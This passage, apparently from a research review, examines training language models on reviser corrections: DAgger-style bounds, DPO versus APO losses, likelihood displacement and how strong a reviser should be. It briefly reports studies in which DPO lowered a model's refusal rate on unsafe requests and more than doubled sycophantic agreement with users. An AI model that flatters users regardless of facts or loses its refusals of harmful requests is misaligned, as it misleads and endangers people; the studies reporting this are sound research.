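All the guarantees so far compare each output with the best output *for the same context*, so they do not count the harm an earlier output did by leading to a bad context. Suppose that at turn 3 an agent deletes a file it needs, then gives the best available output at every later turn. Its regret is zero at every turn except turn 3, where the size of the regret depends on whether the utility covers only that turn or also its consequences. The issue does not arise in the setting Misra and colleagues study,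 because the prompts come from a fixed distribution. None of these papers bounds how the total error grows with the horizon when the student's outputs determine its later states.

More recent work does not appear to fill this gap for correction pairs. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a learner has to find a hidden solution with $L$ steps. The paper's measure of difficulty depends on the feedback after each attempt. With 10 steps and 5 options for each, the difficulty is of the order of 10 million if the learner is told only whether the whole solution is right, 50 if it is told where the first mistake is, and 10 if it is also given the correction. A full demonstration reduces it to a constant. Corrections are therefore much more informative than right-or-wrong feedback in this example, but the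 learner can always restart the same problem, and its mistakes never put it in a new state.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) studies a setting where states do change. A person takes over from a robot or simulated car, and the learner trains with a preference loss on the rejected and corrected actions. The paper's theorem bounds the difference in performance between the learner and the person in terms of the optimisation error, the quality of the preference labels, and the distance between the states in the preference data and the states the trained policy visits. Errors compound because that distance grows. DAgger's proof shows that repeated rounds keep the corresponding error under control, but this theorem does not bound the distance.

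*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) is an older result that does cover episodes with many steps. The learner acts for $H$ steps per episode and can ask an expert to compare two actions in the state it has reached. The expert tends to prefer the action that would lead to more reward if the expert took over afterwards. The regret bound matches the one for AggreVaTe, the variant of DAgger that accounts for how much harm each mistake does, although AggreVaTe also needs the expert's actions and the rewards. So preferences can support a guarantee over many steps. However, the learner proposes both actions, so the expert can't introduce a better one, whereas a reviser could.

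The same idea would extend coactive learning to long tasks. The perceptron's bound holds for any sequence of contexts, even one that depends on earlier outputs. Let the utility of an action be the negative of $Q$, the expected cost if the expert acts from then on, and let the student update its weights only between episodes. The performance difference lemma then adds up the regret over the $H$ states of an episode. Combined with Shivaswamy and Joachims' bound for updates in batches, it limits the average excess cost over $E$ episodes, with no slack, to

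$$\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert\,H}{\alpha\sqrt E}$$

This is linear in $H$ as long as $R\lVert w_*\rVert$ does not grow with the horizon. The choice of action can change $Q$ by at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert$, so this condition again requires mistakes to be recoverable.

Neither paper states this combined result, and its conditions are strict. The expected cost must be a weighted sum of known features. The reviser must correct the student's action wherever it could be better, including in the states that follow the student's mistakes. Each correction must be an improvement for someone who will continue from that state. The proof also relies on the perceptron's update, so it does not cover a large neural network trained with DPO.

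## Does a preference loss learn what the correction teaches?

DPO's loss can be low even when the student often disagrees with the reviser, which breaks a condition of DAgger's theorem. The choice of loss also mattered a great deal in practice when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained a student on their four datasets. On one test, the same corrections improved the student by 7.65 percentage points with another loss and by 0.55 with DPO.

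### The same corrections under five losses

The researchers kept about 29,000 of GPT-4-turbo's corrections from the 32,000 prompts and discarded those that broke the required format or changed the answer's length too much. They trained the student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on each dataset with five losses: DPO, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, a paired version of KTO, and their own two anchored preference optimization (APO) losses, APO-zero and APO-down.

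They tested the student after each of the 18 passes over the data. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of 988 hard questions with known answers, on which the student initially scored 41.45%. The table shows the best of the 18 results as a gain in percentage points.

| Training data | DPO | Fine-tuning | KTO | APO-zero | APO-down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction pairs | 0.55 | 0.65 | 2.15 | **7.65** | −1.05 |
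| On-policy judge | 4.00 | 0.65 | 2.45 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 | −1.95 | −1.00 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| Stronger preferred (fresh answers) | −5.00 | 2.45 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The two APO losses use the reward implied by DPO, $r(y) = \beta\Delta(y)$, which is positive if an answer has become more likely since training began:

$$\text{APO-zero} = -\sigma\big(r(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(r(y_l)\big) \qquad\quad \text{APO-down} = \sigma\big(r(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

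APO-zero raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one further. APO-zero is the better fit when the chosen answers are better than the student's own. But suppose the chosen answers score 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the student's usual answers 9. Making the chosen answers more likely would then make the student worse, so APO-down is the better fit.

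The results mostly follow this rule. APO-down did best on the off-policy judged pairs, where most chosen answers came from weaker models. APO-zero did best on GPT-4-turbo's corrections, which should be better than the student's answers, while APO-down harmed the student. The exception is the fresh answers, which GPT-4-turbo also wrote. On those, every preference loss made the student worse and only fine-tuning helped.

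The 7.65-point gain calls for caution because it is the best of 18 scores on the test itself, and a single score on the 988 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaged over the 18 scores, training on the corrections gained 2.93 points with APO-zero and lost 1.68 with DPO. Slightly more than half of the 7.65 points came from one source of trivia questions, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell by 4.7 points. The fine-tuning results for corrections and on-policy judged pairs have the same maximum, mean and standard deviation, which may be a copying error.

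DPO looks much better on a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, released two months later, where it gained 5.05 points from the corrections, compared with 5.95 for APO-zero. The datasets ranked differently on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers. There, the best result was 7.63 points with on-policy judged pairs, while the best with corrections was 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust AlpacaEval less because its judge has no known answers to check against.

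The most consistent finding is that corrections did better than fresh answers from the same strong model. With DPO, they did so on both sets of questions (0.55 against −5.00, and 5.05 against −3.10) and on AlpacaEval. APO-zero's advantage over DPO is less certain.

### How both answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so very different students can have the same loss. The table shows three invented outcomes of training with $\beta = 0.1$ on the shortened restaurant pair, in which the reviser changed "two" to "three".

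| Next word after "Paris has" | Before training | Student A | Student B | Student C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "three" (chosen) | 30% | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| "two" (rejected) | 60% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Anything else | 10% | 8.2% | 69.4% | 96.9% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Chance of disagreeing with the reviser | 70% | 10% | 70% | 97% |
| Cross-entropy on "three" | 1.20 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 3.51 |

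All three students make "three" 50 times as likely as "two", so DPO assigns them the same loss. That ratio keeps the probability of "two" below 2%, so a low loss ensures that the student rarely repeats the mistake in the pair. But the student may replace that mistake with something other than the correction.

Real models can end up like Student C. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement* when the chosen answers become less likely even though the preference loss falls. They produced it by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

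A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, its hidden state, and scores each next word by comparing that state with the word's vector. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors have a single dimension that runs from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so learning to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state towards agreement. One unit step raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. A student that starts with 60% on "No", 35% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes" has 18% on "No", 1% on "Never" and 81% on "Yes" after two steps.

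Real training also changes the word vectors, which works against this effect. Still, Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen word's probability falls more, or rises less, the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected word's. One-word corrections may therefore lower the right word's probability, or raise it less, because the right and wrong words are often of the same kind. If number words lay along a line, correcting "two" to "three" would raise the score of "four" more than that of "three".

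For longer answers, the same researchers derive a similarity score from the hidden states. The score is $a\cdot b - a\cdot a$, where $a$ is the sum of the hidden-state vectors over the chosen answer and $b$ is the sum over the rejected one. Higher scores predict more displacement. When they trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement.

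Edit distance did not predict displacement, although Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pairs with few edits were a cause. If two answers are nearly identical, $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal and the score is close to zero, whereas a pair with a much longer rejected answer can score higher. Similar wording alone therefore doesn't show that a correction pair will cause displacement.

The effect can be serious. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

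Later papers describe the same pattern. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, the chosen answer's reward under DPO rose at first and then fell steadily. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues similarly found that DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and like APO-down later on held-out pairs from all four datasets. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that when the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, that probability shifts to answers outside the training data, as it does for Student C. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on one pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but it also made answers with similar meanings more likely. Displacement may partly come from many such side effects adding up.

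Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one. Those answers would also count as disagreements under DAgger's theorem, so a student that doesn't meet the theorem's condition may still perform well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Contrast or the quality of the chosen answer?

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute their result to contrast: the two answers in a pair differ in little besides what matters. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude instead that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They used a reward model to sort existing answers into five quality levels and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst answer always rejected, raising the chosen answer from low quality to the best increased the AlpacaEval score from 25.8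 to 36.5. With the best answer always chosen, lowering the rejected answer from high quality to the worst increased the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. Widening the quality gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another.

Their theory points the same way. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

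$$\pi(y\,|\,x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_l(y\,|\,x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected answers from the reference model, this is exactly the distribution of chosen answers. Pan and colleagues also show that if the rejected answers always come from the *current* student and $\beta$ is small, DPO is close to fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In their test with UltraFeedback data, the two scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval.

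Correction pairs violate the independence assumption because the reviser starts from the rejected answer. This makes no difference at the first step of training. Every pair has the same weight at that step, as the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows, and DPO on corrections acts on average like fine-tuning on them. Chen and Yuille proved this link for single actions. After the first step, the weights differ between pairs and the stored answers become outdated, so the equivalence need not hold for most of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' training. On the fresh answers, fine-tuning gained 2.45 points while DPO lost 5.00.

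There is also strong evidence that a contrast between two answers can teach something neither answer could teach alone. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a student whose answers had 5.9 bold headings on average. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. The student learned to add headings even though every example had fewer than its own average answer.

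The exponent $1/\beta$ helps explain why it went so far. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, so an answer that is twice as common among the chosen items as among the rejected ones is weighted by a factor of 1,024 at the minimum of the loss. This amplification is bad for imitation, because a reviser who adds one heading does not want 81, but it is useful if the goal is to improve beyond the examples.

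Geng and colleagues found the same benefit on ordinary benchmarks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student on pairs in which the chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 57.5. With chosen answers from much stronger models, the student reached 63.0. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a similar case. Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers made the student worse on every task in the comparison, but DPO greatly improved it when those same answers were the chosen items and a very small model's answers were the rejected ones.

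The two sides partly measure different things. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval. Raising the quality of the chosen answer from low to best on UltraFeedback raised scores on their other four benchmarks by 1 to 6 points. Geng and colleagues also find that the quality of the chosen answer matters, but only until it reaches roughly the student's own level.

More importantly for corrections, both studies vary how much the two answers differ in quality, not how similar their text is. *DCRM* (2025) combines the two by measuring the reward gap in a pair relative to the distance between the answers, in edits and in probability. A good correction has a large reward gap and a small distance. Only D'Oosterlinck and colleagues test the effect of similar text directly, by comparing corrections with fresh answers written by the same strong model. The quality of the chosen answers alone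 is unlikely to explain their result, because the fresh answers should be about as good as the corrections. But the corrections are also better than the student's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show that similar text would help if the corrections were poor.

A contrastive loss can also pick up unintended differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts more than doubled after its DPO stage. Pairs that relied only on the difference in model size led to more of this sycophancy than pairs chosen by a judge. Corrections leave less room for such differences, but a reviser's habits can still introduce them. The student's AlpacaEval answers were on average 966 characters longer after DPO on D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' corrections, and 520 characters longer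 after APO-zero.

### Which added terms bound disagreement

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive to remedy displacement. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model trained with DPO-Positive, explains that the method adds a penalty if the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. The penalty applies to Student C, whose probability for "three" fell from 30% to 3%, but not to Student B, who still disagrees with the reviser 70% of the time. DPO-Positive can therefore stop the student from getting worse on the chosen answers, but it does not bound disagreement.

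APO-zero pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, but its value does not bound disagreement either. Students A, B and C have nearly equal APO-zero losses of −0.114, −0.113 and −0.109. A student that gives "three" a probability of 3% and "two" a probability of one in a million has a lower loss than any of them, at −0.23.

What does restore the condition is a supervised term on the chosen answer, with some weight $\lambda > 0$:

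$$\text{total loss} = \text{DPO loss} \;-\; \lambda\log \pi_\theta(y_w\,|\,x)$$

The DPO part is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at most the total loss divided by $\lambda$. The chance of disagreement is at most the cross-entropy. With $\lambda = 1$, the total losses for Students A, B and C are 0.59, 1.69 and 4.00, so the loss now separates them. The total gives a loose bound for Student A (59%, against a true figure of 10%), and a smaller $\lambda$ makes this bound looser. Tracking the cross-entropy by itself is better, since it gives a bound of 11%.

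Some experiments support adding supervision. In Razin and colleagues' refusal test, a fine-tuning term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further. But filtering does not change what a low DPO loss implies, and it discards most of the labels.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the difficult pairs but train on them with a different loss. They use DPO on pairs whose two answers have clearly different quality ratings, then fine-tune on the chosen answers from the remaining pairs. Compared with DPO alone, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered its score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 20.4% to 16.6%. "Small margin" here means a small difference in ratings, so a correction that changes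 one word can have a large margin if that word was the mistake.

The supervised term bounds disagreement only on the states in the training data. After the first edit in a full-answer correction, those states come from the reviser rather than the student. The term also averages mostly over tokens the reviser copied, so it can be small even when the error on the few changed tokens is large.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this by using cross-entropy on only the edited tokens instead of a preference loss. The student, Qwen3-32B, writes out its reasoning under an instruction such as using only capital letters or a particular language. An editor, which is a script or GPT-5 depending on the instruction, finds the first violation and replaces as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The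 student continues from the edited text, and this repeats until the reasoning complies. The training target is therefore an action in a state that the student reached, apart from earlier edits. A second loss term keeps the student close to the original model on the text between edits.

| Training method | Follows the reasoning instruction (%) | Olympiad-level maths (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 61 |
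| Fine-tuning on the whole edited text | 40 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's full answers | 92 | 43 |
| Cross-entropy on edited tokens, fixed data | 87 | 57 |
| Cross-entropy on edited tokens, fresh data from the current student | 97 | 59 |

The second and fourth rows use the same edited texts, so the difference between 40% and 87% comes from how the loss treats them. Fresh data raised compliance further, as expected from DAgger. But on three kinds of instruction that were not in the training data, the student trained on fixed data did better (68% against 34%).

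These instructions are easier to check than most reasoning errors, and one or two tokens can switch the student into another language. The loss also covers only the places where the editor found a violation, not every state the student visits. Yakovleva and colleagues write out a DPO version of their method but leave a systematic comparison to future work, so it is unclear whether a preference loss on the same edits would do better or worse.

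## How much stronger than the student should the reviser be?

No study gives an ideal gap in strength between reviser and student. The reviser has to be right where the student is wrong, but strength beyond that can be useless or even harmful. In work by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the student learned more from GPT-4-turbo's corrections than from answers GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, so the strength of the source is not all that matters. A large gap causes trouble if the student cannot represent the reviser's policy, if the correction reads unlike anything the student would write, or if the correction starts an approach that the student cannot finish.

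### A policy the student cannot represent

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is one the student could learn. A small model that imitates a much larger one may not satisfy this assumption, a situation called *misspecification*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close the student can then get to the best policy it is able to represent. They look for guarantees of the form

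$$D^2(\pi^*,\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D^2(\pi^*,\pi) \;+\; \text{an error that shrinks with more data}$$

where $D^2$ is again the squared Hellinger distance between the answers that two policies produce. The minimum is the error of the best available policy, and $C$ is the factor by which training amplifies it. With realizability the minimum is zero and $C$ doesn't matter. Without it, $C$ for ordinary log loss can grow in proportion to the horizon $H$, however much data there is.

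To see how this can happen, suppose that answers have 1,000 tokens, the reviser considers only one token right at each point, and the student can become only one of two policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On most prompts | Always matches the reviser | 0.04% chance of a mistake at each token |
| On one prompt in 10,000 | Gives each of the reviser's tokens a probability of 1% | 0.04% chance of a mistake at each token |
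| Average log loss per answer | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Answers with at least one mistake | 0.01% | 33% |

Policy A is nearly perfect, but its log loss on each rare prompt is about 4,605, because each token adds about 4.6. Policy B has the lower average loss, so training selects B, and more data would not change that. The harm B does depends on how easily its mistakes can be repaired. If B errs at the same rate in the states it reaches itself, DAgger's bound on its excess cost is $u \times 1{,}000 \times 0.0004 = 0.4u$, which is small when repair is easy.

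Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that chooses the policy one step at a time can avoid amplification proportional to $H$ in the worst case. This includes Ross and Bagnell's interactive method with a separate policy for each step, so interaction does not always prevent amplification. But in the proof's example, the best policy's error is only $2^{-H}$. With 50 steps, even 50 times that error is about $4\times10^{-14}$, which is negligible. Whether other interactive methods can avoid the amplification is an open question.

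A method that compares the probabilities of whole answers keeps $C$ constant but is impractical to compute. When the reviser's token probabilities are available, a partial remedy is to mix a little of the reviser's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm. This limits the penalty for any one token, so rare failures like A's count for less. Correction pairs don't allow this because they contain only text.

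None of these results are stated in terms of benchmark scores. A strong reviser that writes simply could be easier for the student to represent than a weaker one with a complicated style.

### Learning the style of the correction

Even if the student can represent the reviser's policy, a few thousand corrections may mostly teach it to sound like the reviser. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the score of a target token is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the student already gives that token. In the restaurant example, if the student gives "three" a probability of 30%, correcting "two" to "three" contributes 0.7. If the reviser also replaces 20 other words with ones the student gives 5% each, those replacements contribute 0.95 each, or 19 in total, and the corrected number makes up less than 4% of the sum. In DPO's first step, the tokens of the chosen answer contribute in the same proportions.

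*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that students learned better from reasoning they had generated themselves than from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The paper attributes this to the stronger model's different level of abstraction and notation, which require the student to adapt to a new style while also becoming more capable.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest experiment on size in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 maths problems and averaged each student's scores over five maths tests. One comparison was between a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter one. The other was between two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that writes short solutions and one that reasons at length and reconsiders its steps. The table shows the average scores for the six Qwen2.5 students.

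| Student's parameters | 3B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, but the evidence is thin. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single extra right answer raises the average by about 0.7 points, nearly the whole difference for the 1.5B student. The effect of long reasoning is clearer, and that comparison used two teachers of the same size, so how a teacher writes may matter more than how large it is.

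The 3B student's smaller teacher was the same model as the student, so training on solutions from a model 24 times its size raised its score only 0.3 points more than training on its own. Mixing one part large-teacher solutions with four parts small-teacher solutions raised its score to 45.8, about six points above either source alone. The student could evidently learn something useful from the large teacher's solutions when most of its examples were familiar.

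The words whose ranking changed most during fine-tuning were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This fits the idea that students pick up the teacher's style, though "wait" isn't purely stylistic, since in long reasoning it often begins a check of an earlier step. A student can also copy the style without acquiring the underlying ability. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on DeepSeek's long reasoning often got stuck repeating itself, which accounted for over 60% of its wrong answers.

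Li and colleagues also found that a 1.5B model specialised in maths had less trouble learning from strong teachers than a general model of the same size. A student's existing knowledge, as well as its size, therefore affects what it can learn from a reviser.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for preference pairs. It defines a pair as difficult if models trained with DPO on other pairs have a high loss on it. Across four students of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4-turbo by 9.4%. A separate test with students of three sizes added pairs from easiest to hardest. Performance peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter student and after 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

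Wrong labels could also make pairs look difficult. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the most difficult 40%, which didn't help. But reversing them all would help only if more than half were wrong, so the test doesn't rule out a substantial minority of errors. Their measure of difficulty also concerns whether the student can *rank* the two answers. A strong reviser's correction may be very easy to rank, because its style is recognizable, and still be too hard for the student to write. Discarding difficult pairs would keep such corrections.

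In *BOUND* (2026), a method for training search agents, a teacher corrects the student's action at a given state. To filter out stylistic differences, the method removes pairs of original and corrected actions that differ only superficially. It doesn't remove stylistic changes from pairs that also correct a real mistake.

### Corrections the student cannot continue

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe two ways a good action can be useless to a learner. A humanoid robot may be able to complete a backflip from the halfway point but never reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole, as a person would, and then fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch. They recommend comparing a student with the best policy it can carry out and having it practise on the states that policy visits.

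Something similar to the peg example can happen in text. A reviser might replace a student's clumsy case-by-case argument with the first line of an elegant proof. The student can learn to write that line, but if it can't complete the proof, it may do worse than it would have with the clumsy argument.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models can finish a solution that a stronger model started. They gave each model the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning on problems that it had solved at most once in eight attempts. On maths problems that were too hard for all ten models tested, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. It made no difference if the partial reasoning came from the teacher whose solutions the model had trained on. On each model's own set of unsolved problems, the success rate was between 20% and 35%. Scores on programming problems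 reached 47%, but most of the partial reasoning there already contained the answer.

The stronger model's text came before the student had written anything, whereas a correction usually follows the student's own work and may be much shorter. In *Speculative Thinking* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model changed about 20% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output while the smaller model was writing. This raised the smaller model's accuracy considerably, so it could evidently use the changes. But the larger model stayed available throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the smaller one could have finished alone after a single correction.

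In a second test relevant to choosing a reviser, Li and Goyal interrupted models' correct reasoning with a passage about a different problem and checked whether they still reached the right answer. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the maths benchmarks (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. An irrelevant passage is an artificial mistake, but DAgger needs an expert that can act well from the student's bad states, and a high benchmark score doesn't show that a model can do this. Students trained on a teacher's solutions also inherited its poor recovery, even when every solution was correct.

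### Replacing only what the teacher finds implausible

The gap can also make the teacher's advice worse, because a weak student may write text unlike anything the teacher has seen. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, try to prevent this by sharing the writing:

1. The student proposes the next token.
2. If the token is among the teacher's 25 most likely, it stays. Otherwise the teacher samples a replacement.
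3. The student continues from the resulting text.
4. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of the finished text.

The teacher replaces many tokens early in training and fewer later. In DAgger, the expert's share of the actions can also shrink over time, but here the rate depends on the student's progress. A simpler schedule, which used reference answers for the first half of training and the student's own text for the second, did worse, often even worse than using just one of the two throughout.

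The method helped most when the student started out badly. A 7-billion-parameter teacher trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student to translate from Assamese, a language with little training data. The student scored 36.1 on a measure of translation quality when trained on its own unfiltered text, 73.3 when trained on reference translations, and 75.3 when trained on the shared text. One of the smaller Qwen student's unfiltered translations repeated the phrase "in the past" over and over, which leaves a teacher little usable text to correct. When the Gemma student first had some ordinary fine-tuning on the task, it reached 74.6 with its own text and 75.0 with the shared text. Most of the problem was therefore the student's poor start, which ordinary fine-tuning could fix with less computation.

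Accepting any of the teacher's top 25 tokens is lenient. There are only ten digits, so a wrong digit will often pass. The text then continues from the mistake, and the teacher's probabilities show the student what to do next. A correction pair lacks these labels. But the teacher's replacements may be words the student would almost never write, since the rule uses only the teacher's ranking.

### Revisers no stronger than the student

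Geng and colleagues showed in their delta learning experiments that preference pairs can help even when both answers come from models weaker than the student. They also tested how the quality gap between the two models affects the gains. They kept an 8-billion-parameter student fixed and built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the larger model's answer always chosen. GPT-4o rated each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's gains grew with the difference in average rating up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

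Only two datasets made the student worse, those that paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid answers that were better than its own. Correction pairs avoid this problem because the rejected answer is the student's own.

They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier, where the true labelling rule and every model are directions in space. A model is more accurate the smaller its angle to the true direction. Training towards a stronger teacher's labels and away from a weaker one's moves the student, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference points partly towards the truth even if both teachers are poor. The student can still get worse if the difference also reinforces its existing errors, but this is unlikely in a space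 with many dimensions, where independent errors are nearly at right angles.

In a correction pair, the student takes the place of the weaker teacher. The paper doesn't discuss this case, but its condition for improvement then simplifies to

$$\alpha_c > \alpha_0\,\rho$$

$\alpha_c$ is the cosine of the angle between the reviser and the truth, $\alpha_0$ is the cosine of the angle between the student and the truth, and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the reviser and the student. If the student is better than chance, any reviser more accurate than the student meets the condition. A less accurate reviser can also meet it if its mistakes differ from the student's.

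Suppose the student is 70.5% accurate ($\alpha_0=0.6$) and the reviser only 66.7% ($\alpha_c=0.5$). If their errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the right-hand side is 0.18, so training helps at first. Halfway between the two models, the student is 73.9% accurate, because some of the errors cancel. Further training brings it down to the reviser's 66.7% and then lower. If the errors are as similar as these accuracies allow, the right-hand side is about 0.6 and the student gets worse from the start. A weak reviser from a different model family might therefore be more useful than a smaller model from the student's own family, though this extrapolates far from a linear classifier.

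*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) trains a student on answers from a smaller model. The method compares the smaller model before and after preference training, and generates answers by favouring words that the training made more likely. The student is first fine-tuned on these answers, then trained with DPO to prefer them to its own. With a 3-billion-parameter smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's average score on two chat benchmarks rose from 35.2 to 52.7.

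However, the helper was weak mainly in size. After ordinary preference training, it already scored 37.8 on the same benchmarks, more than the student did before training. The student's score on school-level maths barely changed (80.4% before and 80.2% after), so it probably gained a better way of answering rather than more ability. A 7B student also gained more from a 7B helper than from a 1.5B one.

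### What minimal revision does to the gap

A reviser that changes as little as possible keeps most of the answer in the student's own words, so the student has less of the reviser's style to copy. This may be why Yakovleva and colleagues' student lost much less of its maths ability when trained on just the edited tokens than when trained on GPT-5's full answers. Small edits also bring the target closer to what the student can represent, since the target is the student's own policy with some repairs.

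But a small edit can require much more ability than the student has. If a student writes "17 × 24 = 398", a reviser can fix it by changing the result to 408. The edit looks natural, but a student that can't do this multiplication without intermediate steps learns at most one fact from it. A longer correction that first works out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 would be more useful. The best edit is probably the smallest one that the student could have produced and can continue from, so it depends on the student.

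No published study appears to vary the strength of the reviser while keeping the student and its answers fixed. The two experiments that varied the strength of the chosen answer's source used fresh answers rather than revisions. Misra and colleagues used the same model as both the strong and the weak editor, so the editors didn't differ in ability.

The missing experiment would start with one student's wrong answers to several thousand maths and programming problems. Revisers of different sizes from one model family, including the student, would correct these answers under the same instructions, and would also write fresh answers for comparison. One version would use only problems that every reviser corrected successfully, so that stronger revisers would not have the advantage of producing more right answers. Another would keep all the corrections, since fixing more mistakes is the main reason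 to use a stronger reviser.

Measuring two things before training would help explain the results: the probability the student assigns to the changed words, and how often it reaches the right answer when it continues from the first edit. If strong revisers' corrections taught less and the probability was low, style would be the likely cause. If the student rarely reached the right answer, it probably couldn't complete the solution the edit began. If both measurements were high but the student still failed to fit the corrections after ample training, it might be unable to represent them. The experiment should also compare DPO with cross-entropy on the edited words, because a weakness of the loss could otherwise be mistaken for a weakness of the reviser.

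## What if the corrected outputs came from another policy?

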